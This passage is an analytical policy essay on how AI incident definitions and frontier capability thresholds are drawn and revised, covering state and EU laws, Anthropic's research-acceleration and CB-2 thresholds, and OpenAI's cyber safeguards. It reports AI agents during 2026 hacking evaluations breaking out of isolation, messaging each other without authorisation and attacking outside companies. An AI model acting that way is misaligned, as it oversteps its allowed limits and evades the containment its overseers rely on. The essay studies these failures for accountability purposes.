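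Lawmakers had reasons to set the bar high. They wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, and an office that receives a report of every odd result will struggle to find the important ones. But they also wrote that timely reports should inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", and an emerging risk has usually not yet caused a death. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which may close part of the gap. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to revise the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not the definition of "critical safety incident".

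New York started with a broader definition and then narrowed it. Under the RAISE Act as legislators passed it in 2025, a "safety incident" included an event that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the law firm Willkie (2025). A near miss could have met that definition. Legislators amended the act in 2026, before it took effect. The text published by the New York State Senate now uses the term "critical safety incident", and its provisions on stolen weights, catastrophic harm and loss of control match California's, including the requirement of death, injury or catastrophic harm.

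No embarrassing event seems to have prompted the amendment. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* presents it as an effort to bring the two states' laws closer together, which should make it easier for companies to comply with both. New York still kept a stricter deadline. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York gives them 72 hours, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A developer therefore can't postpone the deadline by delaying its decision about how to classify the event, but the deadline doesn't apply to events that fall outside the definition of an incident.

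The European Union's AI Act has a wider definition in one sense. Article 3(49) covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Harm to one person is enough. The article doesn't mention evaluations, but the act exempts testing done before a system or model reaches the market, unless it takes place in real-world conditions.

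The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, classifies near misses separately from incidents. It defines an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, and an "AI hazard" as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. A developer that uses these terms can truthfully report no incidents in a year with a dozen hazards. The distinction is useful as long as the developer also publishes the number of hazards, because the incident count alone is misleading.

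None of these definitions depends on whether the developer intended harm. California's comes closest to a test of intent, since it requires a model to use deceptive techniques for a particular purpose, but the intent would be the model's. The exception for evaluations depends on the testers' purpose, and that became important in the summer of 2026.

### Breaches during tests in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of the agents' hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* it released the next month. METR, which investigated independently, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated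 had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the evaluations had been misconfigured. In September, the UK's AI Security Institute published results from tests run entirely in simulation, so no real organisation was attacked. The Next Web (2026) reported that an early version of OpenAI's Astra, with some of its safeguards switched off, had attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

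OpenAI called the break-in at Hugging Face an incident in the title of its report, but that is different from classifying it as a critical safety incident under California law. Breaking into a company's computers doesn't normally injure anyone, so unless the damage was enormous, the break-in could qualify only as a case of deception. The agents communicated in ways that OpenAI hadn't authorized, but a lawyer could dispute whether this was a deceptive technique, or whether it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

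OpenAI would have more trouble relying on the exception for evaluations, which covers deception only in a test "designed to elicit" that deception. OpenAI designed its evaluation to test how well the agents could hack, which isn't obviously a test of whether they will deceive their developer and get around its controls. If lawyers read the exception more loosely, a developer could exclude almost any such failure by pointing out that it happened during a test, and tests are where developers give their most capable models the most freedom.

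In the OECD's terms, the break-in was at least a hazard. It was an incident if unauthorised access counts as harm to property or a breach of a relevant legal obligation. Under the EU's definition, someone would have to show that any harm to property was serious. The events of those three days in July could therefore appear as an incident in one register, as a hazard in another and not at all in a third, without anyone lying or changing a definition.

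Outsiders can't easily find out whether a company notified California. The state exempts reports of critical safety incidents from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. A company's silence about a report is therefore no evidence that it didn't make one. New York's law could not have required anything that summer, because enforcement begins in January 2027. The deadlines also depend on what the developer knows. California's 15 days run from discovery, so the gap between Anthropic's evaluations in April and its announcement in July does not by itself show that it missed the deadline. In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed the attack before the developer knew that its agents were involved.

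### "The test was misconfigured"

A misconfigured test may well be the correct explanation for a breach, and it can be an important one. Suppose a developer tells a model that every computer it can reach is part of the exercise, but a mistake in the network settings has connected the model to the real internet. If the model then attacks a real company, it has done what its testers asked, as far as it could tell. The attack would be weak evidence against the claim that the model respects the limits it is given. It resembles the eight runs with the out-of-date permissions file, in which the agent did only what the file allowed.

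To judge whether that fits a particular breach, investigators would need to know what the testers told the model, whether there were signs that the target was real, and whether the model noticed them and carried on. If the model recognised a real company's systems and attacked anyway, that is evidence about how it behaves, even if a faulty setting gave it the opportunity. Until someone has checked the logs for this, the breach can't be used to assess the claim that the model respects its limits.

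By contrast, a developer's claim that agents in an evaluation can't reach outside systems covers the network settings, which are a large part of what is supposed to stop the agents. If the settings were wrong and the agents got out, the claim was false, and the misconfiguration explains why. Whatever the cause, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not isolated as they were supposed to be.

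The FAA investigates every runway incursion it learns of and assigns a cause, which may be the pilot, the controller or the driver of a vehicle. It counts the incursion whatever the cause. An AI developer could likewise record a breach as a containment failure caused by misconfiguration. That would also make repeated causes visible. One misconfigured evaluation is a mistake, but if misconfigurations recur over several months, the process for setting up evaluations is probably at fault.

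A serious argument for keeping test results out of incident counts is that a company could otherwise improve its record by testing less. The 29.2% attack rate in the AI Security Institute's simulated runs is worrying, but a good test ought to reveal such behaviour, and penalising the developer for it would discourage the most useful kind of evidence. OpenAI revised its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach, and it will need honest test results to judge whether the new rules work.

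This argument covers effects that stay inside the test, but not effects on an outside company that never agreed to take part. A workable rule would depend on whether anything happened beyond the boundary the testers had set, regardless of their purpose. The institute's simulated attacks would then count as evidence of a hazard, while the break-in at Hugging Face and the breaches Anthropic disclosed would count as incidents, even if they all began with a wrong setting.

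## Replacing a capability threshold: Anthropic's test for AI-driven research, 2024 to 2026

Unlike an incident count, a capability threshold should give warning before anything goes wrong. One of the hardest thresholds to define is the point at which AI starts to speed up AI research. If a model helps build its successor, the successor arrives sooner and can help more with the next one, so people have less and less time to check each model for dangers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added a threshold for this to its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. It has since rewritten the threshold four times, and in November 2026 it declared that it had met the latest version.

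Each rewrite gave a new meaning to the same safety claim, that Anthropic's models are below the AI research threshold.

### From one junior researcher to two years in one

The current text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ends with a log of its own changes. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compared the old and new wording for GovAI, a research centre. The history of the threshold looks like this:

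| Version | What counted as reaching the threshold | What Anthropic then had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can fully automate entry-level AI research, or dramatically accelerate scaling | Upgrade its safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Level 4: "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | Meet its ASL-3 security standard and write an "affirmative case" about misalignment |
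| | Level 5: "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | Go beyond ASL-3 |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | AI that can compress "two years of 2018-2024 AI progress into a single year" | Pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | The same doubling, measured in AI capabilities and not in researchers' productivity | No change |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | A doubling that shows up in the actual pace of progress, or AI that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff | No change |

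ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of protections against misuse and theft that Anthropic had in place by 2026. "Effective scaling" includes better algorithms as well as more computing power.

The 2024 version also demoted an older threshold, for models that can copy themselves and adapt without human help. Reaching it had automatically triggered stronger safeguards, but now led only to more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer believed that such abilities, at the level it had first considered, called for ASL-3 safeguards. The company also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance to show that a model was safe, and now had to make a case that each model was far enough from every threshold.

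In March 2025, Anthropic split the research threshold into level 4, which describes whose job a model can do, and level 5, which describes its effect on the pace of progress. The numbering suggests that Anthropic expected to reach level 4 first.

### The last verdict on level 4

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross level 4. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect two weeks later, no longer included level 4.

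Popper's sets of potential falsifiers show what this did to the claim. Let A be the models that can do a junior researcher's job, and B the models that double the pace of progress. Until February, either kind would have contradicted the claim that Anthropic's models were below its AI research thresholds. Afterwards only the second kind would:

F = A ∪ B

F′ = B

The new claim rules out less than the old one, because a model that can replace a junior researcher without doubling the pace of progress belongs to F but not to F′. Under the text in force since July, Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This addition restores little of what the old claim ruled out. Any model that met it could also do the junior researcher's job, so it would already have crossed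 level 4.

Opus 4.6 appears to be the last model that Anthropic publicly scored against level 4. That verdict still stands, because a later policy can't change what the company found in February. But it is weak because it relies on assessments that Anthropic itself considered too subjective, and "indeterminate" may describe it better than "passed". Any claim by Anthropic today that its more recent models are below level 4 would be untested, as far as the public record shows.

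Declaring level 4 crossed would have required little extra work from Anthropic in the short run, which makes it less likely that Anthropic dropped the level to escape the duty attached to it. That duty was to make an affirmative case identifying the main risks from a model that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them. But when Anthropic launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had already promised a "sabotage risk report" for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the one for Opus 4.6 on the same day as the verdict. ASL-3 protections were also in place.

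The company did give up an obligation for the future. Williams and Freund note that it no longer commits to an affirmative case. It recommends that every developer in the industry make a "strong argument" at the new threshold, and its regular Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis. (Version 3.0 also dropped the company's implied promise to pause.)

### Twice the progress and twice the productivity

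The new threshold has a number in it, but the number is easy to misread. Anthropic gives an example in a footnote to the July version. In an ordinary year, suppose that computing power triples and that algorithms become three times as efficient. The "effective scaleup" for the year is

3 × 3 = 9

Two ordinary years in a row would give

9 × 9 = 81

Progress of this kind multiplies from year to year, so doubling a rate of ninefold a year means getting the factor of 81 (nine times nine) in a single year, not 18 (twice nine).

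Now suppose that AI tools make every researcher twice as productive, and make the generous assumption that algorithms then improve at twice the usual pace. They gain two years' worth of efficiency, or 3 × 3 = 9, while computing power still only triples:

3 × 9 = 27

An ordinary year and a half also gives a factor of 27, since 9^1.5 = 27, so progress is 1.5 times as fast, not twice as fast. If computing power grew at its usual rate, reaching 81 would require algorithms to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which is three times their usual pace.

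The assumption is generous because experiments also require computing power, so researchers who think of twice as many can't necessarily run them all. If, for illustration, the pace of algorithmic progress rose only with the square root of productivity, researchers would have to become nine times as productive to triple that pace and so double the pace of overall progress.

In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 employees. According to The Decoder, their median estimate was that a model called Mythos Preview had made their output four times as large, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. If the threshold meant doubled productivity, a boost near that size would already have crossed it. If it meant doubled overall progress, a fourfold boost would fall short, because under the square-root assumption it doubles the pace of algorithmic progress but makes overall progress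 only 1.5 times as fast.

On 2 April, Anthropic specified in version 3.1 of its policy that "compress two years of progress into a single year" meant progress in aggregate AI capabilities. Readers had pointed out that the phrase could refer to either of two quantities. On its website, Anthropic called the change a clarification that did not significantly alter the substance. In the policy's change log, it also called the change mostly a clarification, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to match the underlying intent.

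The older documents support Anthropic's reading, though a suspicious reader could say the company chose the one under which it had not yet reached the threshold. Level 5 had always concerned the rate of scaling, and Williams and Freund report that Anthropic had already used the phrase about two years of progress to explain level 5 before February. Anthropic's reading is also the more natural one. The clarification still had a practical effect, because the case that productivity had doubled was getting stronger. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. In July, Thomas Kwa argued for METR that, under standard economic assumptions, this figure implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled individual researchers' productivity.

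### The change of July 2026

Version 3.4, from 8 July, dealt with a case that the April wording had left open. Suppose progress from other sources slows, perhaps because new computing power becomes harder to get, and Anthropic's models would improve at half their old pace without AI's help. If AI's help keeps them improving at the old pace, it has doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would otherwise have been, but a graph of the models' abilities shows no change in slope.

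Anthropic decided that this would not count. It wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which each gain brings on a faster one, whereas an unchanged trend might continue without speeding up. That distinction makes sense if the worry is an explosion in capabilities, but less so if the worry is that AI systems do a large share of the research and humans lose track of it, because that could happen at any speed.

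The July text also requires the pace of progress to double relative to both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Version 3.0 instead used "2018-2024 AI progress" as its baseline, which sounds like an average, so the threshold is now harder to meet if progress was unusually fast in some part of those years. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to further acceleration.

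Anthropic admitted in the same log that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

### METR checks the February report

Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models every three to six months. The first came out in February 2026 and concluded that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

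METR reviewed that part of the report and published its findings in May. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because its own later evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in any key field, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so.

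The February claim held up, but most of the supporting evidence arrived after Anthropic made the claim. METR checked the risk of a catastrophe, not whether Opus 4.6 could do a junior researcher's job, so its agreement does not replace a new assessment of level 4.

Another of METR's objections turned out to be important. The report had argued as though the danger would come from AI that fully automates research, but METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before then.

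### From "less than a factor of 2" to 1.97

By its second Risk Report, in August, Anthropic was less confident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's position was that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, and that its clearest evaluations no longer registered improvements in the models. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low and said its models did not meet the threshold, according to a summary carried by Webull. The Next Web also reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can demand an outside review of these reports, had not asked for one.

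*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the public report's statement that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR later read the unredacted private report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97.

Both statements are accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader of the public version could easily have imagined a figure of 1.3 or 1.5, and METR thought that version understated the acceleration. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

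Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within 1.5%, so a figure of 1.97 can't establish whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold. The August claim that it was below is best described as indeterminate. That is a better result than "untested", because Anthropic scored evidence under the definition in force and an outsider was able to repeat the calculation.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

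METR published that review on 5 November together with a broader study of Anthropic's research. The broader study ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's researchers had access to scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and training, and interviews with staff.

They used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score, and compared how fast its models' scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was about 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence as well, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

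The estimate depends on which models it includes. Anthropic had reported 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5, the safety document released with the model. METR got a higher figure because it included models the public had never seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these had finished training between July and October. People outside the company who calculate the index without such models can therefore miss part of the acceleration.

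METR was confident that Anthropic's computing power had not begun to grow faster and so could not explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't account for how long it has lasted. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because staff had put little effort into them and one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's rate of progress.

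The interval around 1.9 includes 2, so it does not settle whether Anthropic had met the threshold. Some further complications suggest that it had, and others that it had not.

METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, comparing against that period exaggerates the acceleration. Under Anthropic's policy, the comparison should be with the fastest extended progress. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may improve more on these than on others.

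The policy's other baseline, the rate to expect without AI, is harder still to beat if part of the speed-up has other causes. Take METR's central figures and treat the causes as though they simply add up. The pace has risen by 0.9, and 20% of that didn't come from AI, so without AI Anthropic would now be progressing at

1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18

times its old pace. With AI it is progressing at 1.9 times its old pace, and

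1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6

which is well short of a doubling. Even the top of METR's interval, 2.8, comes out at only about 2.1. The causes may well interact, in which case this sum is too simple, but it shows how much hangs on the choice of baseline.

However, the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who read the study alongside Anthropic's policy and thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

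Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help competitors speed up too. That danger is real, but the redactions also mean that the public can't repeat the test. METR takes no payment for its reviews, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies give it access to their models.

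### Met by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during these weeks and had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant passage. In the filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In an amended filing on 2 November, the company added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

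On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus again, in the same filing that set a price range for the shares, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic now said it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It also deleted a statement that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

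The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2. According to the system card, quoted by Zinner, the company did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic also did not think the model was close to replacing the company's whole research staff.

As Zinner observes, both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. Counting expectations makes sense because a model's benchmark scores reflect research from months earlier, so a company that waited for the scores to prove a doubling would get its warning late. But expectations are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. METR says Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing forecasts for future models, among other things, and the prospectus doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind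 or how fast it expects progress to become.

It is also unclear what the determination obliges Anthropic to do. Its policy sets out plans for a company at this threshold, including ambitious research into security, centralised logs of all critical development work, and Risk Reports that at least one outside expert reviews. But a stricter, more detailed rule on outside review applies when a report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the threshold. In November, Anthropic had met its threshold without naming any model that had crossed it, so whether the stricter rule already applied depends on how the company reads its own policy.

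McCandlish had promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood under the policy. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination a week later, so investors who read the prospectus closely learned of it before people who follow the policy. The newest entry on the company's policy page was still the August Risk Report.

### A line that moved, or a vague line made measurable

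The timing in February looks bad, because Anthropic dropped level 4 just 14 days after saying that it was having trouble ruling that level out. A comprehensive rewrite takes longer than two weeks, so Anthropic can't have started it in response to that one verdict. But the company had already mentioned the difficulty when it released Opus 4.5.

Anthropic's stated reasons don't fully explain the change. The main one, as Williams and Freund describe it, is that a company that slows down alone may fall behind less careful competitors. That is a reason to change what a company must do at a threshold, but it has no bearing on whether replacing a junior researcher is the right place to put one. The other reason comes closer to explaining the change. Because reaching a threshold triggered costly safeguards, or even a pause, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. That is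 also a reason to treat the verdict on Opus 4.6 with more caution, though the incentive was weaker at level 4 than at level 5.

A better defence of the new test is that level 4 measured the wrong thing. METR was told that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, and to a lesser extent by working autonomously. If the November determination is right, Anthropic has reached something like level 5 without anyone having shown that it reached level 4, so the two levels were not successive stages of one progression. A company that checked only whether a model could do a junior researcher's job might have missed the acceleration.

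The new test is also easier to measure. METR, an outside organisation, could calculate 1.97 from Anthropic's figures and disagree with how the company presented them. It probably could not have done the same for the old threshold, "fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher", without running the trial itself. But the measurable part of the new test is only the slope of an index. Anthropic still has to judge which baseline to use, how much of the change is due to AI, and what it expects next, and it has redacted much of what others would need to judge for themselves.

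Both readings are partly right, but they fit different revisions. In February Anthropic removed the part of the old threshold that its models seemed to be approaching, and to that extent it moved the threshold. The April revision mostly made the remaining part clearer. The July revision narrowed that part for a reason that doesn't depend on any model's score. The narrowing made little difference, because METR found that the actual pace of progress had risen.

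Anthropic declared the replacement threshold met eight and a half months after introducing it. That counts strongly against calling the new threshold an immunizing move, a redefinition that protects a claim from refutation. A company that wanted a threshold it could never meet would not have written one that could be met on the basis of expectation, and would hardly have announced to investors that it had done so. Under the current definition, the claim that Anthropic is below its AI research threshold is false by the company's own account.

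The original threshold, set in October 2024, could be met in either of two ways, one of which was a dramatic acceleration. If Anthropic's expectations are correct, its research is crossing that threshold too, whether or not its models can replace a junior researcher.

Level 4 remains unsettled, and the nearest thing to evidence is an index that Anthropic published in September. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises, much as many junior researchers work. But 26% is far from all of the work, and Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any of the areas that Anthropic measured. The index also covers the company's research as a whole, without separating out the work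 a new recruit would do, so it can't replace a trial in which Claude takes on a junior researcher's assignments and somebody judges the results.

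## Clarifying or reinterpreting a threshold as models approach it

Anthropic called its April 2026 rewording of the AI research threshold a clarification, which implies that the threshold itself did not move. If that is right, the company's earlier statements about its models still hold without new testing, a claim it couldn't make if it had moved the threshold.

A simple test can tell the two apart. Unless a definition is perfectly precise, some cases are clearly over the line, some are clearly under it, and the rest are borderline. A clarification may settle the borderline cases either way, but it should leave every clear case on the same side as before. Let O be the cases clearly over the line under the old wording and U the cases clearly under it, and let O′ and U′ be the same under the new wording. The change is a clarification if

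O ⊆ O′ and U ⊆ U′

Suppose again that the robot firm's manual counts any overnight stay in hospital as serious. A man knocked down by a robot reaches the emergency ward at two in the morning and goes home at seven. The manual doesn't settle whether he stayed overnight, so the firm can rule on his case and call the ruling a clarification. The 48-hour rule isn't a clarification, because the cyclist's night in hospital clearly counted as serious under the manual and would no longer count.

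Companies sometimes clarify a rule and change it at the same time. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy and listed where it had not met the letter of the policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic said its new policy clarified the ambiguous definition of the interval and also extended it to six months. The extension was the bigger change, because an evaluation in the fifth month would clearly have been late before and is now on time. Anyone who remembered only the clarification would have missed this. Anthropic disclosed all of it, and extended the interval because rushed evaluations were worse.

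The test depends on knowing which cases were clear, and a company's account after a dispute has begun is poor evidence of that. Its earlier rulings and any examples it published with the rule are better evidence.

A change can also pass the test and still favour the company. Few people look closely at a threshold's wording until a model comes close to it, so the newest model is often a borderline case when the company clarifies the wording. A developer that settled every borderline case in its own favour would end up with the most favourable threshold the original wording allowed, without reclassifying any clear case. Even if the new wording clearly puts a borderline model on one side, the earlier claim about that model remains indeterminate.

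### From helping a team to replacing a specialist

Anthropic has one threshold for AI that helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one, CB-2, for novel weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It has described the higher danger in several ways. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs". *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, describes the CB-2 wording before May 2026 as focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams".

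Under version 3.3 of the policy, which took effect on 26 May 2026, a model instead crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic explains that such a model would let a well-resourced team do the whole job, from design to use, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

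Footnotes in the current policy define several of these terms more precisely. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from top programmes. A "small number" of specialists means hundreds, for example. The weapons must be able to cause events at least comparable to COVID-19. "Otherwise" refers, for example, to a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. Like the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's threshold, this fixed date keeps the added help from shrinking as other tools improve.

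Anthropic says on its policy page and in the policy's change log that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by ConductAtlas, it calls the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". Both descriptions could be true if the old wording expressed the intent badly. But people outside the company had only the wording to go by, so a change that keeps the intent can still change the threshold they relied on.

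Anthropic also gave a reason for thinking that its earlier verdicts were safe. It believed that the arguments in past system cards for why a model hadn't crossed the old threshold would also show that the model hadn't crossed the new one. Let A be the set of models that cross the old threshold, and B the set that cross the new one. Anthropic's belief is that any model outside A is also outside B, or

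B ⊆ A

This is true whether the two thresholds are the same or the new one is much harder to reach. The robot firm's 48-hour rule would pass the same check, because any good argument that nobody stayed in hospital overnight is also a good argument that nobody stayed for 48 hours. To show that it had only clarified the threshold, Anthropic would also have to show that a model clearly over the old threshold is still over the new one, which it can't do with arguments about models it had found to be below the threshold.

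The new wording does seem harder to meet. A model that can replace a world-leading specialist certainly helps a team, but a model can help a team a great deal without replacing the specialist. For example, a model might halve the time a team needs for most of its work but leave it stuck at a step that only a specialist could get past. That model may well meet a threshold for significant help, but it does not meet one for substitution.

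The change from "moderately resourced" to "well-resourced" could have the opposite effect, since a richer team can do more with the same model. But it probably doesn't make much difference, because a team with a few million dollars and some recent doctoral graduates sounds a lot like a moderately resourced "expert-backed" team.

Anthropic had done the opposite with its AI research threshold three months earlier, when it dropped the test of whether a model could replace a junior researcher.

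### The verdict on Mythos 5

Two weeks after the new wording took effect, Anthropic applied it to a model for which the change in wording could matter. *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, dated 9 June 2026, reported that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

Under the new wording, these two findings are consistent, because a model can give significant uplift without replacing a specialist. It is much less clear that the old wording would have led to the same verdict. If significant help to an expert-backed team was enough to cross the old threshold, Mythos 5, as Anthropic describes it, seems to have crossed it.

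Mythos 5 could still have been below the old threshold. Its uplift might have concerned known weapons more than novel ones, been useful only to groups with more money than a "moderately resourced" team has, or been significant but too small to make a catastrophic weapon attainable. Anthropic could settle this by scoring the same results under both wordings. Unless it has done so, the claim that Mythos 5 is below CB-2 as it stood before 26 May is untested. The argument about past system cards doesn't help, because it infers a model's status under the new threshold from its status under the old one, and the claim about Mythos 5 requires the reverse inference.

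The timing deserves some suspicion, because developers evaluate a model before they write its system card, and Anthropic may well have had early results for Mythos 5 when it settled on the new wording. But it also had a reason for the change that doesn't depend on any result. Almost any capable assistant helps an expert team a little, so a threshold based on help depends entirely on how much help counts as significant. A threshold based on whether the model can substitute for a specialist is more definite.

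A threshold based on substitution isn't necessarily easier to test than one based on help. Evaluators can measure help by comparing what teams achieve with and without a model, then deciding how large a difference matters. To measure substitution, they would have to compare the model with members of a group of only a few hundred people worldwide, and nobody can responsibly complete that comparison. Under either wording, evaluators have to rely on partial tests and expert judgment.

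Anthropic also had less to gain from a verdict of "not crossed" than under its older policies. Its plan for a model over CB-2 is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more potential uses, identify the most worrying routes to the weapons that threshold covers, and share recommendations with policymakers. The much tougher security listed beside that plan is a recommendation to the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow on its own. Anthropic also published the finding about uplift next to the verdict, which gave outsiders a reason to ask what the old wording would have meant for Mythos 5.

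### GPT-5.3-Codex and a condition in the next column

A company can change what a rule requires without changing its wording. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out each capability level in a table with columns for the capability, the risk and the safeguards.

For High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protections against misalignment (a model that deceives staff or sabotages research, for example) when OpenAI deploys a model internally on a large scale, with no other condition. In the neighbouring risk column, however, OpenAI writes that models that could get round its technical safeguards could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", compromise its ability to track every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a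 long series of actions, such as those needed for a cyberattack, without human direction.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) ends its discussion of internal deployment with a note on this row of the table. OpenAI had "recently realized" that the row's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every model with High cyber capability needs the misalignment safeguards. It had meant to require them only for models that also have long-range autonomy, and it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had it. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact. It acknowledged that such monitoring can't prevent harm in the way a report on internal safeguards would have to demonstrate.

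The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, which would also violate California's Senate Bill 53. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI was confident it had complied. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, had read the relevant documents and didn't find them ambiguous. He thought OpenAI was claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

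Each side can find support in the framework. OpenAI's best argument comes from the procedure for choosing safeguards. Staff identify the plausible ways a risk could arise in a particular deployment, then choose safeguards for each. If the danger arises only when a model has long-range autonomy, and this model doesn't have it, there is nothing for the safeguards to prevent. OpenAI can also point to the column's heading, which calls its contents "guidelines".

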